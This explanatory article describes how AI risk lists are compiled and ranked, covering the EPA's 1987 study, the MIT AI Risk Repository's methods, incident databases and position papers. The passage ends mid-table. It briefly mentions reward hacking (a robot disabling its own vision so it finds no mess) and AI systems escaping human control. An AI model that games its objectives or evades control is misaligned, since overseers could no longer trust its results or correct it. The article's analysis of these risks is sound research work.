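# How lists of risks from advanced AI are compiled and ranked

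## What lists of AI risks are for and why they are ranked

A list of AI risks describes harms that could result from building or using artificial intelligence (AI). Universities, companies, standards bodies and governments publish these lists. Some compilers try to include every risk. Others name only a few, or rank many by importance, so that people with a budget know which risks to address first.

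Two lists of AI risks can have very little in common. The AI Risk Repository, the public database behind the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, holds more than 1,700 risks. Discrimination comes first in its numbering, though the order doesn't indicate importance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, leaves out discrimination and has three entries: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and the capability of AI systems to speed up AI development.

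The lists differ so much partly because OpenAI set criteria for including a risk. As OpenAI explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (AI must add to the danger that existed already) and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Discrimination fits these criteria badly because it is an old harm that builds up case by case. A list's purpose also matters. OpenAI keeps another list for the same technology but for different readers. It appears in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, and covers cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Unlike the first list, it includes manipulation and omits AI self-improvement, at least under that name.

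### Basic terms

Suppose a criminal gang uses an AI system to write malware, breaks into a hospital's network and locks the patient records until the hospital pays a ransom. The *harm* is what people lose through delayed treatment, the ransom payment and the breach of privacy. The *risk* is the possibility of that harm, judged by how likely it is and how bad it would be. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk in much the same way. ISO 31000 (2018), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines it more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes unexpected benefits as well as the harmful outcomes that lists of AI risks cover.

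An *inventory* is a list meant to include every recognised risk, without showing which ones matter most. The AI Risk Repository is an inventory, and the attack on the hospital belongs there under a heading for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. That heading is part of a *taxonomy*, a set of categories for sorting risks. A *ranking* is a list ordered by how much each risk matters, according to a stated measure. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to score 24 risks, and cyberattacks and weapons ranked third by average severity. A *short list* is a few risks chosen from many for attention, whether ordered or not, such as OpenAI's three.

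A *threat model* is a step-by-step account of how one harm could come about. It specifies who or what causes the harm, the capability involved, the sequence of events, and the resulting loss. In the hospital example, the gang might have no skilled programmers but have access to an AI system that writes working malware. A member of staff opens an infected attachment, the malware spreads through machines with outdated software, and the backups fail. The emergency department closes for a week, and patients die on the longer journey to the next one. An inventory entry such as "cyberattack" covers thousands of such sequences, while a threat model describes one in enough detail for a reader to see where somebody could have stopped it.

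### Why people rank risks

The simplest reason to rank risks is that money and staff are limited. NIST warns that trying to remove risk entirely can backfire, because nobody can prevent every failure, and an organisation that expects to will make triage (deciding what to treat first) impractical or waste scarce resources. It advises organisations to give the most urgent attention to the highest risks in a given setting and, where a risk is unacceptable, to stop development and deployment until they can manage it. Under ISO 31000, an organisation compares its analysis of each risk with criteria it set beforehand, weighs the benefit of each remedy against its cost and effort, and records the order in which it will act.

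Neither body supplies a formula. ISO leaves each organisation to decide how to determine the level of a risk, although Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000 as advising priority by "likelihood-weighted impact". A hospital and a bank could both follow the standard and rank the same malware differently.

Ranking also forces comparisons that organisations otherwise avoid. Morgenstern, who directed the policy analysis office at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), wrote in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987) that the agency's priorities were the sum of decisions each programme made on its own, and that hardly anyone asked which programme gave the best return. The hospital could easily be in the same position. Its security staff can rank intrusions and its doctors can rank misdiagnoses by AI, but neither group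 can tell the director which of the two problems should get the money for the next hire. In October 2026, NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announced draft guidance that addresses this problem by having organisations express technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can weigh them against everything else.

Lists of risks also help organisations coordinate. If a hospital, its insurer and an AI developer use three names for the same attack, they cannot pool what they know. The MIT AI Risk Initiative offers its repository as a common frame of reference for developers, auditors and regulators, among others, and NIST (2026) gives a "common language" as the aim of its draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The need to coordinate is a reason to share a list or a set of categories, but it supports a shared ranking only where organisations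 must also agree on what can wait.

People also rank risks to persuade. People working on environmental policy ranked risks extensively for this and the other reasons long before anyone ranked the risks of AI.

### The EPA's ranking of 1987

In 1986 the head of the EPA commissioned about 75 of the agency's managers and specialists to compare the problems it might tackle. Their report was *Unfinished Business* (1987). They listed 31 problems, divided roughly along the lines of existing programmes and laws. Four work groups spent about nine months ranking the problems by four kinds of risk: cancer, other damage to health, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as poor visibility and corroded materials. They never combined the four rankings. They judged the risk that remained with current controls in place. They also left out how hard each problem would be to control, an omission that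 Morgenstern admits made the project "less threatening to participants".

Much of the work was informed guessing. The staff had decent data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants and little or none on hundreds, perhaps thousands, of others. The groups had to judge whether the known 30 were a small sample of a huge problem or the worst ones, which the agency had sensibly studied first.

No problem came out relatively high on all four kinds of risk, and none came out low on all four. Morgenstern set the results beside national opinion polls and the agency's own effort:

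| Problem | EPA staff's ranking | Public concern | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health, low for ecosystems and welfare | Low | Low |
| Consumer products | High for health, low for ecosystems and welfare | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems and welfare, low for health | Low | Low |
| Accidental releases of toxic chemicals | Relatively high | High (chemical plant accidents) | Low |

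Morgenstern concluded that, overall, the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to its own staff's estimates of risk. GAO's *Environmental Protection* (1991), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, reached the same conclusion about priorities "as reflected in its budget". It pointed to laws that Congress passed in response to public concern, which the agency then spent its money carrying out. The agency's priorities matched public opinion only loosely, however. Accidents at chemical plants frightened people and ranked fairly high with the staff, yet got little effort. GAO also cautioned that the public's ranking came from an opinion poll and was not directly comparable with the staff's.

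The gap also doesn't prove that the public had its facts wrong, because someone could accept every probability in the study and still rank the waste dump first. The staff had deliberately ignored whether a risk is voluntary, familiar or fairly distributed, all of which matter to people.

People used the ranking to argue about environmental policy. William Reilly, a new head of the EPA, asked the agency's Science Advisory Board, which drew on outside experts, to review it. According to EPA Journal (1991), Reilly then used the publication of the board's report to "launch a national debate" on whether science should set environmental priorities. Louisiana State University's law school, which keeps a copy of the EPA's original study online, says the study became "a cudgel" in the fight to require cost-benefit analysis for all environmental protection. Lists of AI risks attract similar political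 attention. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI framework.

### Objections to ranking

Many harms share no common unit. Morgenstern asks whether a low risk of birth defects in future generations is worse than more stomach illness now, and notes that even perfect estimates of both would not settle the question. The advisory board's review, EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), adds the choice between risks to the old and risks to infants, and says that values will always influence such rankings, and should. A convenient unit can also distort priorities. Once the EPA could count cancer cases avoided per dollar, some observers complained that it neglected ecosystems, which it could not count. Anyone compiling a list of AI risks who puts the locked hospital and a biased hiring system on one scale has to make a value judgment, perhaps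 a defensible one, about how many lost job offers equal a death.

Risks also overlap and cause one another. The EPA's staff found that some of their 31 problems overlapped. For example, a waste site that leaks into drinking water could count as a waste problem, a water problem, or both. NIST says that organisations should not consider AI risks in isolation, and ISO notes that any consequence can escalate through "cascading and cumulative effects". Suppose AI-written malware causes an expected loss of $100 million a year, and $60 million of that occurs only because AI developers are racing each other to release systems before they are safe. A list that includes both "cyberattacks" and "competition between developers" at full size would total $160 million, because it counts $60 million twice. Putting the whole loss under cyberattacks corrects the total but gives competition a score of zero,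 even though ending the race would prevent $60 million of the loss.

The objection that applies most strongly to AI is that the probabilities have no track record. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days can check whether it rained on about ten of them, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, and that this is a problem when the consequences are severe, which is when a ranking would be most useful. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Leaving such risks off the list would not solve the problem because, as NIST points out, failing to measure a risk does not make it either high or low.

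An agency that refuses to rank its problems still has to divide its budget among them, which ranks them implicitly without anyone having to defend the order. The objections are strong against a single numbered order but weaker against rough groups made separately for each kind of harm, which is what the EPA's staff produced. Some of the board's members still questioned whether the data could support any ranking of risks to human health. The board nonetheless praised the study, mainly because the agency had at last compared its problems with each other.

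### Size of risk and value of effort

*Unfinished Business* ranked problems by size, but someone deciding how to spend money needs to know how much harm the next dollar will prevent. That depends on a risk's size, how *tractable* it is (how far effort can reduce it) and how *neglected* it is (how little effort it already gets). GAO distinguished size from tractability in 1988, when it told the EPA to put resources into problems that pose the greatest risk "and are most amenable to remedy". The advisory board's first recommendation in 1990 was also to pursue the best opportunities for reducing risk.

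The two orders can be opposite. In a hypothetical country, AI-written malware has a 10% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, and fraud with AI-cloned voices has a 50% chance of causing a $400 million loss. Multiplying probability by loss gives an expected loss of $1 billion a year for malware and $200 million for fraud. Malware therefore ranks first by size, with five times the expected loss.

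Now let the country spend $500 million a year against malware and $10 million against fraud, and assume that in both cases each doubling of spending removes a fifth of the remaining loss. If L is the expected loss, S the current spending and x the extra money, the loss averted is

L × (1 − 0.8^d), where d = log₂((S + x) / S) is the number of doublings that x buys.

An extra $10 million doubles the spending on fraud, so d = 1 and the country averts a fifth of the $200 million loss, or $40 million. The same sum raises spending on malware by only 2%, which is about 0.029 of a doubling and averts roughly $6.4 million. Fraud now ranks first by value of effort, at about six times the value for malware. Both risks are equally tractable, so neglect alone has reversed the order. If fraud were less tractable, so that a doubling removed only 2% of the loss, the extra money would avert $4 million and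 malware would rank first again.

Morgenstern knew that the 1987 study lacked this half of the calculation, but still suspected that the EPA should move money towards high-risk problems that were receiving little effort. Morgenstern reasoned that the first actions against a problem usually achieve the most per dollar, and that first actions against a large problem are likely to be very good value. Morgenstern had done no analysis to support this, but the case was fairly easy because the problems were both large and neglected. When the larger problem is the less neglected one, as with the malware and the fraud, a ranking by size isn't enough to choose between them without some estimate of tractability.

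A ranking of risks is a poor guide to what an agency can safely cut. Industrial water pollution posed a fairly low risk to health in 1987, and Morgenstern suggests that heavy spending was the reason. If an official had stopped that spending because of the low rank, the pollution might have returned.

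## How broad inventories collect and sort risks

The AI Risk Repository combines existing lists of AI risks. Its compilers looked for documents that already classified these risks, copied out the categories, and sorted them. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure in *The AI Risk Repository*, published in *Patterns*, in enough detail to show where other choices would have changed the list.

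### From 17,288 records to 74 documents

The team searched Scopus, a large index of academic literature, and seven preprint servers in April 2024. The search returned documents whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI ("artificial intelligence", "artificial general intelligence" or their abbreviations), a word for a classification ("framework", "review" or some form of "taxonomy") and a word for danger ("risk", "harm" or "hazard"). It would have missed a paper on "threats from machine learning" that used none of these words. References, citations and a first round of expert suggestions brought the total to 17,288 records.

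Two reviewers then judged titles and abstracts using ASReview, a program that learns from each decision and shows the records most likely to be relevant first. They labelled 264 random records to train it. The reviewers planned to stop once they had passed certain minimums, found every paper they already knew to be essential, and seen 50 irrelevant records in a row. They screened 7,945 records and left the other 9,343 unread.

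This shortcut is common in systematic reviews, and the stopping rules aim to catch 95% of relevant documents. Here it nearly missed one of the four essential papers. The program had placed that paper several thousand records below the point where the reviewers met their other stopping conditions, and they noticed only because they knew to look for it. The team attributed this to a bug and switched to a different model, which brought up the paper within its first two records. The reviewers also rechecked records they had rejected.

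The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43, of which 21 came from the database search, 13 from references and citations, and nine from experts. People continued to suggest documents until December 2025, and the team accepted 31 of 122. The last nine added about 200 entries, according to MIT's *Repository Update* (2025). Recommendations therefore supplied 40 of the 74 documents now in the repository, nearly twice as many as the search, so the inventory depends a good deal on who has heard of the project. American institutions account for 22 documents, British ones for 14 and Chinese ones for 11. The most common affiliation is Google DeepMind, with six.

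### What the exclusions may hide

The team left out documents in languages other than English because it lacked the resources to find and translate them. The inventory includes some Chinese work available in English, such as a government framework, but it lacks lists written for readers of Chinese, Arabic or Portuguese. It probably also misses some harms that speakers of those languages notice first, such as a system that gives worse medical advice in their language.

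It also left out documents about a single place or industry. A hospital that consults the repository will find entries on cyberattacks and unreliable systems, but little about how a diagnostic tool fails on a particular scanner. Slattery and colleagues advise readers with such narrow interests to use specialised taxonomies instead.

A third rule excluded documents about a single category of risk, such as a study of unfair decisions. The most detailed accounts of how a harm could happen tend to cover only one category, so the rule would exclude a good threat model for an engineered pandemic but admit a survey that gives pandemics one paragraph. The team added this rule after registering its plan, along with another that excluded documents on the sources of risk or on methods of assessing it. It disclosed both additions but applied the single-category rule loosely. The repository includes a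 report on interactions between AI agents and a paper on harm to animals, even though the entries from each fall under a single subdomain.

The team excluded commentaries, editorials, book chapters and theses as well, because in pilot searches they had added many records but hardly any relevant ones. This rule probably delays the entry of new risks, since a worry can circulate in essays for some time before anyone classifies it. The team also rejected documents that only repeated someone else's classification, which at least limits the copying discussed below.

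### Sorting by cause and by domain

The team copied 1,725 entries from the 74 documents, keeping the original wording. An entry is a category or subcategory in a framework (any structured classification of risks). "Privacy risks" and "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" are separate entries, so the number of distinct risks is much smaller than 1,725.

The team sorted the entries twice. Its *causal taxonomy* classifies each entry by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment, when people start using the system. Each part has a third option, "other", for unclear or mixed cases. The case of the gang that locked the hospital's records would count as human, intentional and post-deployment, which is the most common combination at 18% of entries. Unintentional harms that AI systems cause after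 deployment are second at 14%, and include cases such as a hiring program that has picked up a bias from its training data.

In the repository, 42% of entries have an AI system as the cause and 38% have humans. These figures reflect how people write about AI, because coders followed each document's wording. For example, they put "the model leaks personal data" under AI and "developers fail to protect personal data" under humans. When the repository was new, ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* gave the shares as 51% for AI and 34% for humans. The team has since added documents, which can change the shares even if the risks themselves stay the same.

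The *domain taxonomy* sorts entries by the kind of hazard or harm. It has seven domains, which contain 24 subdomains:

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of entries | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 7% | 52% |
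| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | 19% | 77% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 26% | 78% |

The team built each taxonomy by *best-fit framework synthesis*, in which researchers choose a published scheme, try to sort the entries with it, study the ones that don't fit, revise the scheme and try again. For the taxonomy of causes, they started with Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of pathways to dangerous artificial intelligence* (2016), which combines two times (before or after deployment) with four causes: purpose, mistake, environment, and the AI system's own development. The coders found "cause" too vague to apply, so they replaced it with "actor". A reviewer objected that a gun can kill without being an actor, so they changed it to "entity".

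The domain taxonomy began with the six areas in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Weidinger and colleagues. One member of the MIT team tried sorting 100 entries into these areas. Many of the entries that did not fit concerned technical failure or unsafe behaviour by AI systems, so the team added a seventh domain. It also added subdomains for races between developers and for governance failure. After another 100 entries, the team broadened labels that applied only to language models. The same person then coded the remaining 577 entries, and the team moved dangerous capabilities out of "AI pursuing its own goals" into a separate subdomain. Lethal autonomous weapons had their own heading in one draft but are now grouped with cyberattacks and other weapons. MIT's *Repository Updates* (2024) reported 23 subdomains. The team later added a 24th for multi-agent risks, which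 arise when AI systems interact with one another.

This method is quicker than building a scheme from nothing, but the starting point affects the result. Slattery and colleagues concede that it creates a particular "lens". Discrimination comes first in the repository because it came first in the scheme for language models. AI system safety comes seventh because the team added it last, although it has more entries than any other domain.

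It is also unclear whether other people would sort the entries the same way. A single reviewer coded each entry and took doubtful cases to the team. The two screeners had agreed on 21 of 23 trial records, but they were only choosing which documents to read. Deciding whether AI-generated disinformation belongs under misinformation or misuse is much harder, because the domains overlap and each entry can go in only one. Slattery and colleagues say they have not tested whether independent users can categorise new risks reliably.

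### Coverage, and what a count of mentions measures

Each document in the repository covers between one and 20 of the 24 subdomains, with an average of eight. A company that uses a typical published framework as its checklist will therefore miss two-thirds of the subdomains. Multi-agent risks appear in 7% of the documents. AI welfare, which concerns whether AI systems could suffer or have rights, appears in two documents, or 3%.

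It is tempting to read such figures as a ranking, with discrimination near the top and AI welfare at the bottom. The repository provides two counts that one might use, and they disagree:

| Subdomain | Share of entries | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to toxic content | 8% | 33% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 8% | 56% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 6% | 63% |
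| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 60% |
| Multi-agent risks | 3% | 7% |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 21% |

Toxic content has more entries than cyberattacks and weapons but appears in only about half as many documents, because some documents divide their subject more finely than others. Toxic content has about 120 entries in 24 documents, or five per document, because authors list hate speech, pornography, profanity and so on separately. Cyberattacks and weapons have about 75 entries in 43 documents. The five documents that mention multi-agent risks average roughly nine entries each, so the subject has more entries than competition between developers, which three times as many documents mention.

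Counting documents removes that distortion but assumes the documents are independent, and many are not. Weidinger is first author of three of them, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, with nearly identical categories. The interim and final editions of the *International AI Safety Report* are counted separately, as are two versions of one safety benchmark. At least 27 documents are reviews of existing literature, so they repeat what earlier writers chose to mention. Thirty-two do not describe their method in any detail. If ten frameworks take "environmental harm" from the same earlier paper, the count rises by ten, although only one group has considered the risk.

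Counting how many documents mention a risk can understate new risks. All five documents that cover multi-agent risks date from 2024 or 2025, when companies were beginning to deploy AI agents widely. Older frameworks could hardly have given much space to systems that barely existed, but they stay in the count. A risk can therefore become urgent within a year while the share of documents that mention it changes slowly. Few mentions may also mean that most experts looked at a risk and thought it minor, but readers can't tell from the count whether those experts considered it at all.

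Slattery and colleagues do not present their figures as a ranking. They state that the repository does not capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact.

### How categories change an order

Whoever draws the categories can change which risk comes first, even when every opinion and every record stays the same. Suppose 100 experts each name the AI risk that worries them most. Forty name misuse, 25 job loss, 20 discrimination and 15 loss of control. Misuse leads comfortably. Now an editor decides that "misuse" is too vague and divides it into fraud, cyberattacks, weapons and disinformation, with ten experts in each:

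| Broad categories | Experts | Narrow categories | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 40 | Job loss | 25 |
| Job loss | 25 | Discrimination | 20 |
| Discrimination | 20 | Loss of control | 15 |
| Loss of control | 15 | Fraud | 10 |
| | | Cyberattacks | 10 |
| | | Weapons | 10 |
| | | Disinformation | 10 |

Job loss now leads and the four kinds of misuse share last place, although no expert has changed their mind. When a category with *s* votes is split into *k* equal parts, each part stays ahead of a rival with *t* votes only if *s*/*k* is greater than *t*. Misuse had 40 votes and job loss had 25, so even splitting misuse into two halves of 20 would put job loss ahead. If the editor then separated job loss among clerks from job loss among artists, discrimination would come first.

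In the repository, for example, "AI pursuing its own goals" has 7% of the entries and "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" has 5%. An earlier draft combined them into one subdomain, which would now hold about 12% and be the largest, since no current subdomain exceeds 8%. The team had a sensible reason to separate them, because one describes how a system behaves and the other describes what it is able to do. But anyone who ranks the subdomains by their share of entries will now see two middling concerns instead of one dominant one.

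The effect is much weaker in the count of documents. The two subdomains appear in 49% and 26% of the documents, but mostly in the same ones, so a merged category would appear in only 51%. Each document counts only once per category, so splitting or merging categories matters less when they appear in the same documents. It matters most when each person or record can go in only one category, as with the 100 experts above. Researchers who sort open survey answers also have to choose whether to split or merge categories.

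No set of categories is neutral. Fraud and bioweapons are both misuse, but they call for different remedies, and a police force would have little use for a list that merged them. A compiler can fix the categories before counting, publish results for both broad and narrow categories, and check whether the top risk stays first after a reasonable split. The choice of categories also affects later work, since Saeri and colleagues had their experts score these same 24 subdomains.

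### Inventories of recorded incidents

One can also build an inventory from events. The AI Incident Database, which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, is a public archive of reports that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Members of the public and experts submit reports, and editors review them. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 109 incidents that the database gained between February and April 2026:

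| Type of incident | Number added |
|---|---|
| Scams and consumer fraud with synthetic media | 22 |
| Political misinformation and influence operations | 16 |
| Misuse of private data, identity, voice or likeness | 12 |
| Synthetic sexual images and sexual harassment | 11 |
| Unreliable legal, policy and press documents | 10 |
| Chatbots and companions, including self-harm | 9 |
| Policing and other institutional decisions | 7 |
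| Vehicles, robots and medical devices | 7 |
| AI agents failing at delegated work | 7 |
| Cybersecurity and malicious automation | 5 |
| Gambling and profiling | 3 |

This order also depends on how the categories are defined. The repository's definition of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation includes creating humiliating or sexual imagery. Under that definition, most of the 11 sexual-image incidents would be counted with the 22 scams, and the leading category would grow from about a fifth of the total to nearly a third.

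The ranking depends just as much on where the editors look. During those months, Atherton was searching news sources in south-eastern Europe for cases that the database had missed. Nine of the 22 scams come from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, including a fake video of a well-known doctor selling a miracle cream. Without these nine, scams would fall to 13, behind political misinformation at 16. The comparison is rough, because the search also turned up at least one political case, but it shows that one editor's reading can decide which category ranks first. Some of the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, so the table records what the editors found during the three months and is a poor guide to what happened in that period.

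MIT's *How is AI harming us?* presents a larger analysis, in which a language model sorts 1,600 incidents from the same database by the repository's taxonomies. Malicious actors form the largest domain and AI system safety the second. The differences from the documents are considerable:

- Socioeconomic and environmental harm appears in 77% of the repository's documents. In the incident data, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* never shows more than three cases in a year between 2015 and 2025.
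- Within misuse, 60% of documents mention cyberattacks and weapons and 37% mention fraud. Among recorded incidents, MIT finds that fraud and manipulation make up the vast majority.
- Harms that arise before deployment account for 13% of the repository's entries but only 2% of incidents.

Some of the gap must come from writers who worry about the wrong things, but much of it arises because some harms are easier to report than others. A deepfake scam has a victim, a date and a video that a journalist can embed, while a slow fall in wages caused by AI has none of these. Companies can also keep quiet about a break-in, whereas a fake celebrity advertisement is meant to be seen by the public.

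The automatic sorting adds some error. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) estimated from spot checks that the tool gave roughly 20% of incidents a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. MIT now says on one page that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but says on another that no systematic validation is complete. Mylius also found that the repository's taxonomy has no categories for some outcomes that policymakers care about, such as deaths and financial losses, and added a separate scale for them.

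The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), automatically collects events from news reports. It held about 19,533 of them in early December 2026, some twelve times as many as MIT had classified. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts such events into 14 clusters and tracks each cluster's share of coverage over time. Shares are safer to read than totals here because the number of incidents in the news has grown, even though it has fallen as a proportion of all AI news.

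A language model writes the monitor's labels, and some are doubtful. On 1 December 2026, it labeled one event an incident, meaning that harm had occurred. That event combined a real breach of Canadian government networks with a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network. A separate entry that day appears to cover the same Canadian breach.

The AI Incident Database cannot include a catastrophe that has not happened, so the absence of one is weak evidence that the risk is small. A disaster that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill a million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths a year. Yet the probability that it does not happen in ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so an archive covering those years would most likely contain no trace of it.

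The OECD's monitor partly fills this gap because it also lists *hazards*, which are events or developments that could plausibly lead to harm. Its hazards for 1 December include a warning from British regulators that AI could undermine the encryption banks rely on, and a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent AI could reduce the value of the world's assets by up to $500 trillion. However, the monitor includes a future harm only if the press reports it, and then counts it as one entry, the same as an Indiana state trooper's use of an AI licence-plate reader to track an ex-husband's car.

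## How position papers and expert reports choose a few concerns

The compilers of the AI Risk Repository searched first and then decided what to keep. Position papers start from a view about which risks deserve attention and argue for it. This approach is faster and allows a paper to name a risk before anyone has classified it, but nobody can rerun the procedure to see whether it produces the same list. A reader has to examine the paper's stated rule for choosing risks and what that rule excludes.

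### Four lists, 2016 to 2023

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, looked for problems that were "ready for experimentation today" and relevant to the most advanced systems. Much of the public discussion of AI accidents at the time concerned superintelligent machines pursuing the wrong goal, and the paper said such scenarios could make the discussion needlessly speculative. It covered only accidents, meaning harm that the designer did not intend. This excluded privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, though the paper expressed strong support for work on all of these.

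They chose five problems, grouped them by where the design goes wrong, and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

| What goes wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The designer sets the wrong goal | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker |
| The designer sets the wrong goal | Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess |
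| The goal is right but costly to check | Scalable oversight | Throw away a lost phone because it can seldom ask whose it is |
| The goal is right but the learning fails | Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| The goal is right but the learning fails | Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor |

The order follows this grouping and does not rank the problems by severity. The rule also favours problems that researchers can test soon, so it would have excluded a grave risk that nobody knew how to study in a laboratory.

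*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) became a standard reference. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used its groups to explain AI safety, but noted that a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues had widened the subject to include monitoring and systemic effects. The 2016 list was specific enough for critics to test. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of its five problems with real cases. One case for safe exploration was the self-driving Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, the kind of failure the list describes. But the operator had been looking at a phone, and Uber's managers rarely reviewed operators' behaviour, though they could. The US accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".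 The list has no entry for safety culture because it sorts failures by steps in the technical design.

Another of their cases fits the list better. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an IBM system meant to recommend treatments. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the system was trained on guidelines and journal articles instead. Regulators then approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines, but four cases were too few to change the system's advice. This is an example of the problem of a goal that is hard to check. Raji and Dobbe also ask whether anyone should use machine learning for such a task at all, a question missing from the 2016 list.

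A few hand-picked cases can't show how often organisations rather than designs are to blame, but they are enough to show that a company would be unwise to use the five problems as a checklist before releasing a product. Leaving out organisational causes matters less in a research agenda, which is what the paper offered.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger et al., 2021) limits its list to one technology. It covers 21 risks, some established and some anticipated, drawn from computer science, linguistics and the social sciences. It sorts them into six kinds of harm, in no order of importance: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of private or dangerous information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from talking to human-like systems, and effects on jobs, access and the environment. These categories leave little room for the risk that an AI system itself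 behaves dangerously. The paper's most visible influence is on the MIT repository's domain taxonomy, which grew out of a later version of the scheme.

In 2023 Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which covers only very large disasters and sorts them by cause. The four causes are people who use AI maliciously, races between companies or countries, organisations that are careless or badly run, and AI systems that escape human control. Again the order is not a ranking, but sorting by cause does change which risks stand out. Competition between developers is one of the four headings here but a very small subdomain in the MIT repository. The conduct of Uber's managers would also fit under the heading for organisations.

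In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) criticise the overview by Hendrycks and colleagues for never mentioning that AI systems might suffer. They think that questions about the moral status of AI could do as much damage as misuse, accidents and loss of control, and they treat the omission as one sign that these questions are neglected. They may be right, but as with the rarely mentioned risks in the repository, a reader can't tell whether Hendrycks and colleagues dismissed the risk or never considered it.

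The *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation that Hendrycks directs, is the shortest list of the period and names only one risk from AI, extinction. It says in a single sentence that reducing this risk should be "a global priority" alongside other risks to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no cause, probability or remedy. The organisers said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to show how many experts took them seriously. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had written in 2016 that accidents could be discussed without invoking extreme scenarios. Governments held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England five months after the statement, although the timing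 alone does not prove that it influenced them.

### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders at Bletchley asked for evidence to inform decisions about general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the second edition of the resulting report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs its writing team of more than 30 people. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, and the published list of nominators includes China but not the United States. Senior researchers, civil society groups and companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also commented on a draft.

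It is unclear how much the governments influenced the choice of risks. The British government commissioned the report, and according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the panel "shapes the scope". Bengio and colleagues write that the panel gave only technical feedback and that the writers had full discretion over the content. The difference matters because the scope changed between editions. The first, in January 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, all of which the second drops. Bengio and colleagues say that they narrowed the report after "extensive consultation", but they don't say who asked for the change.

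The new rule is to cover "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI systems can do. One reason is that a United Nations scientific panel is looking at AI's broader effects. The other is what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, in which governments may choose useless or harmful measures if they act early, but may act too late if they wait for proof. They argue that this dilemma is most severe where scientific understanding is weakest, and that a careful review is most useful there.

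That approach is sensible for choosing a review's topics, but it is a bad way to find the largest risks. Unfair discrimination, one of the most widely mentioned risks in the MIT repository, is missing here, partly because others are already studying it. Anyone who compared the two editions without reading the explanation might conclude that bias had become less serious within a year.

Eight risks remain, in three groups. *Malicious use* is deliberate harm by people, *malfunctions* are failures or unexpected behaviour of the AI system, and *systemic risks* result from widespread use across society. The length given to each varies:

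| Group | Risk | Pages | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and crime | 5 | Many documented cases, little data on how common they are |
| Malicious use | Influence and manipulation | 7 | Clear effects in experiments, real use not yet widespread |
| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | 7 | Attackers already use AI, but defenders may gain as much |
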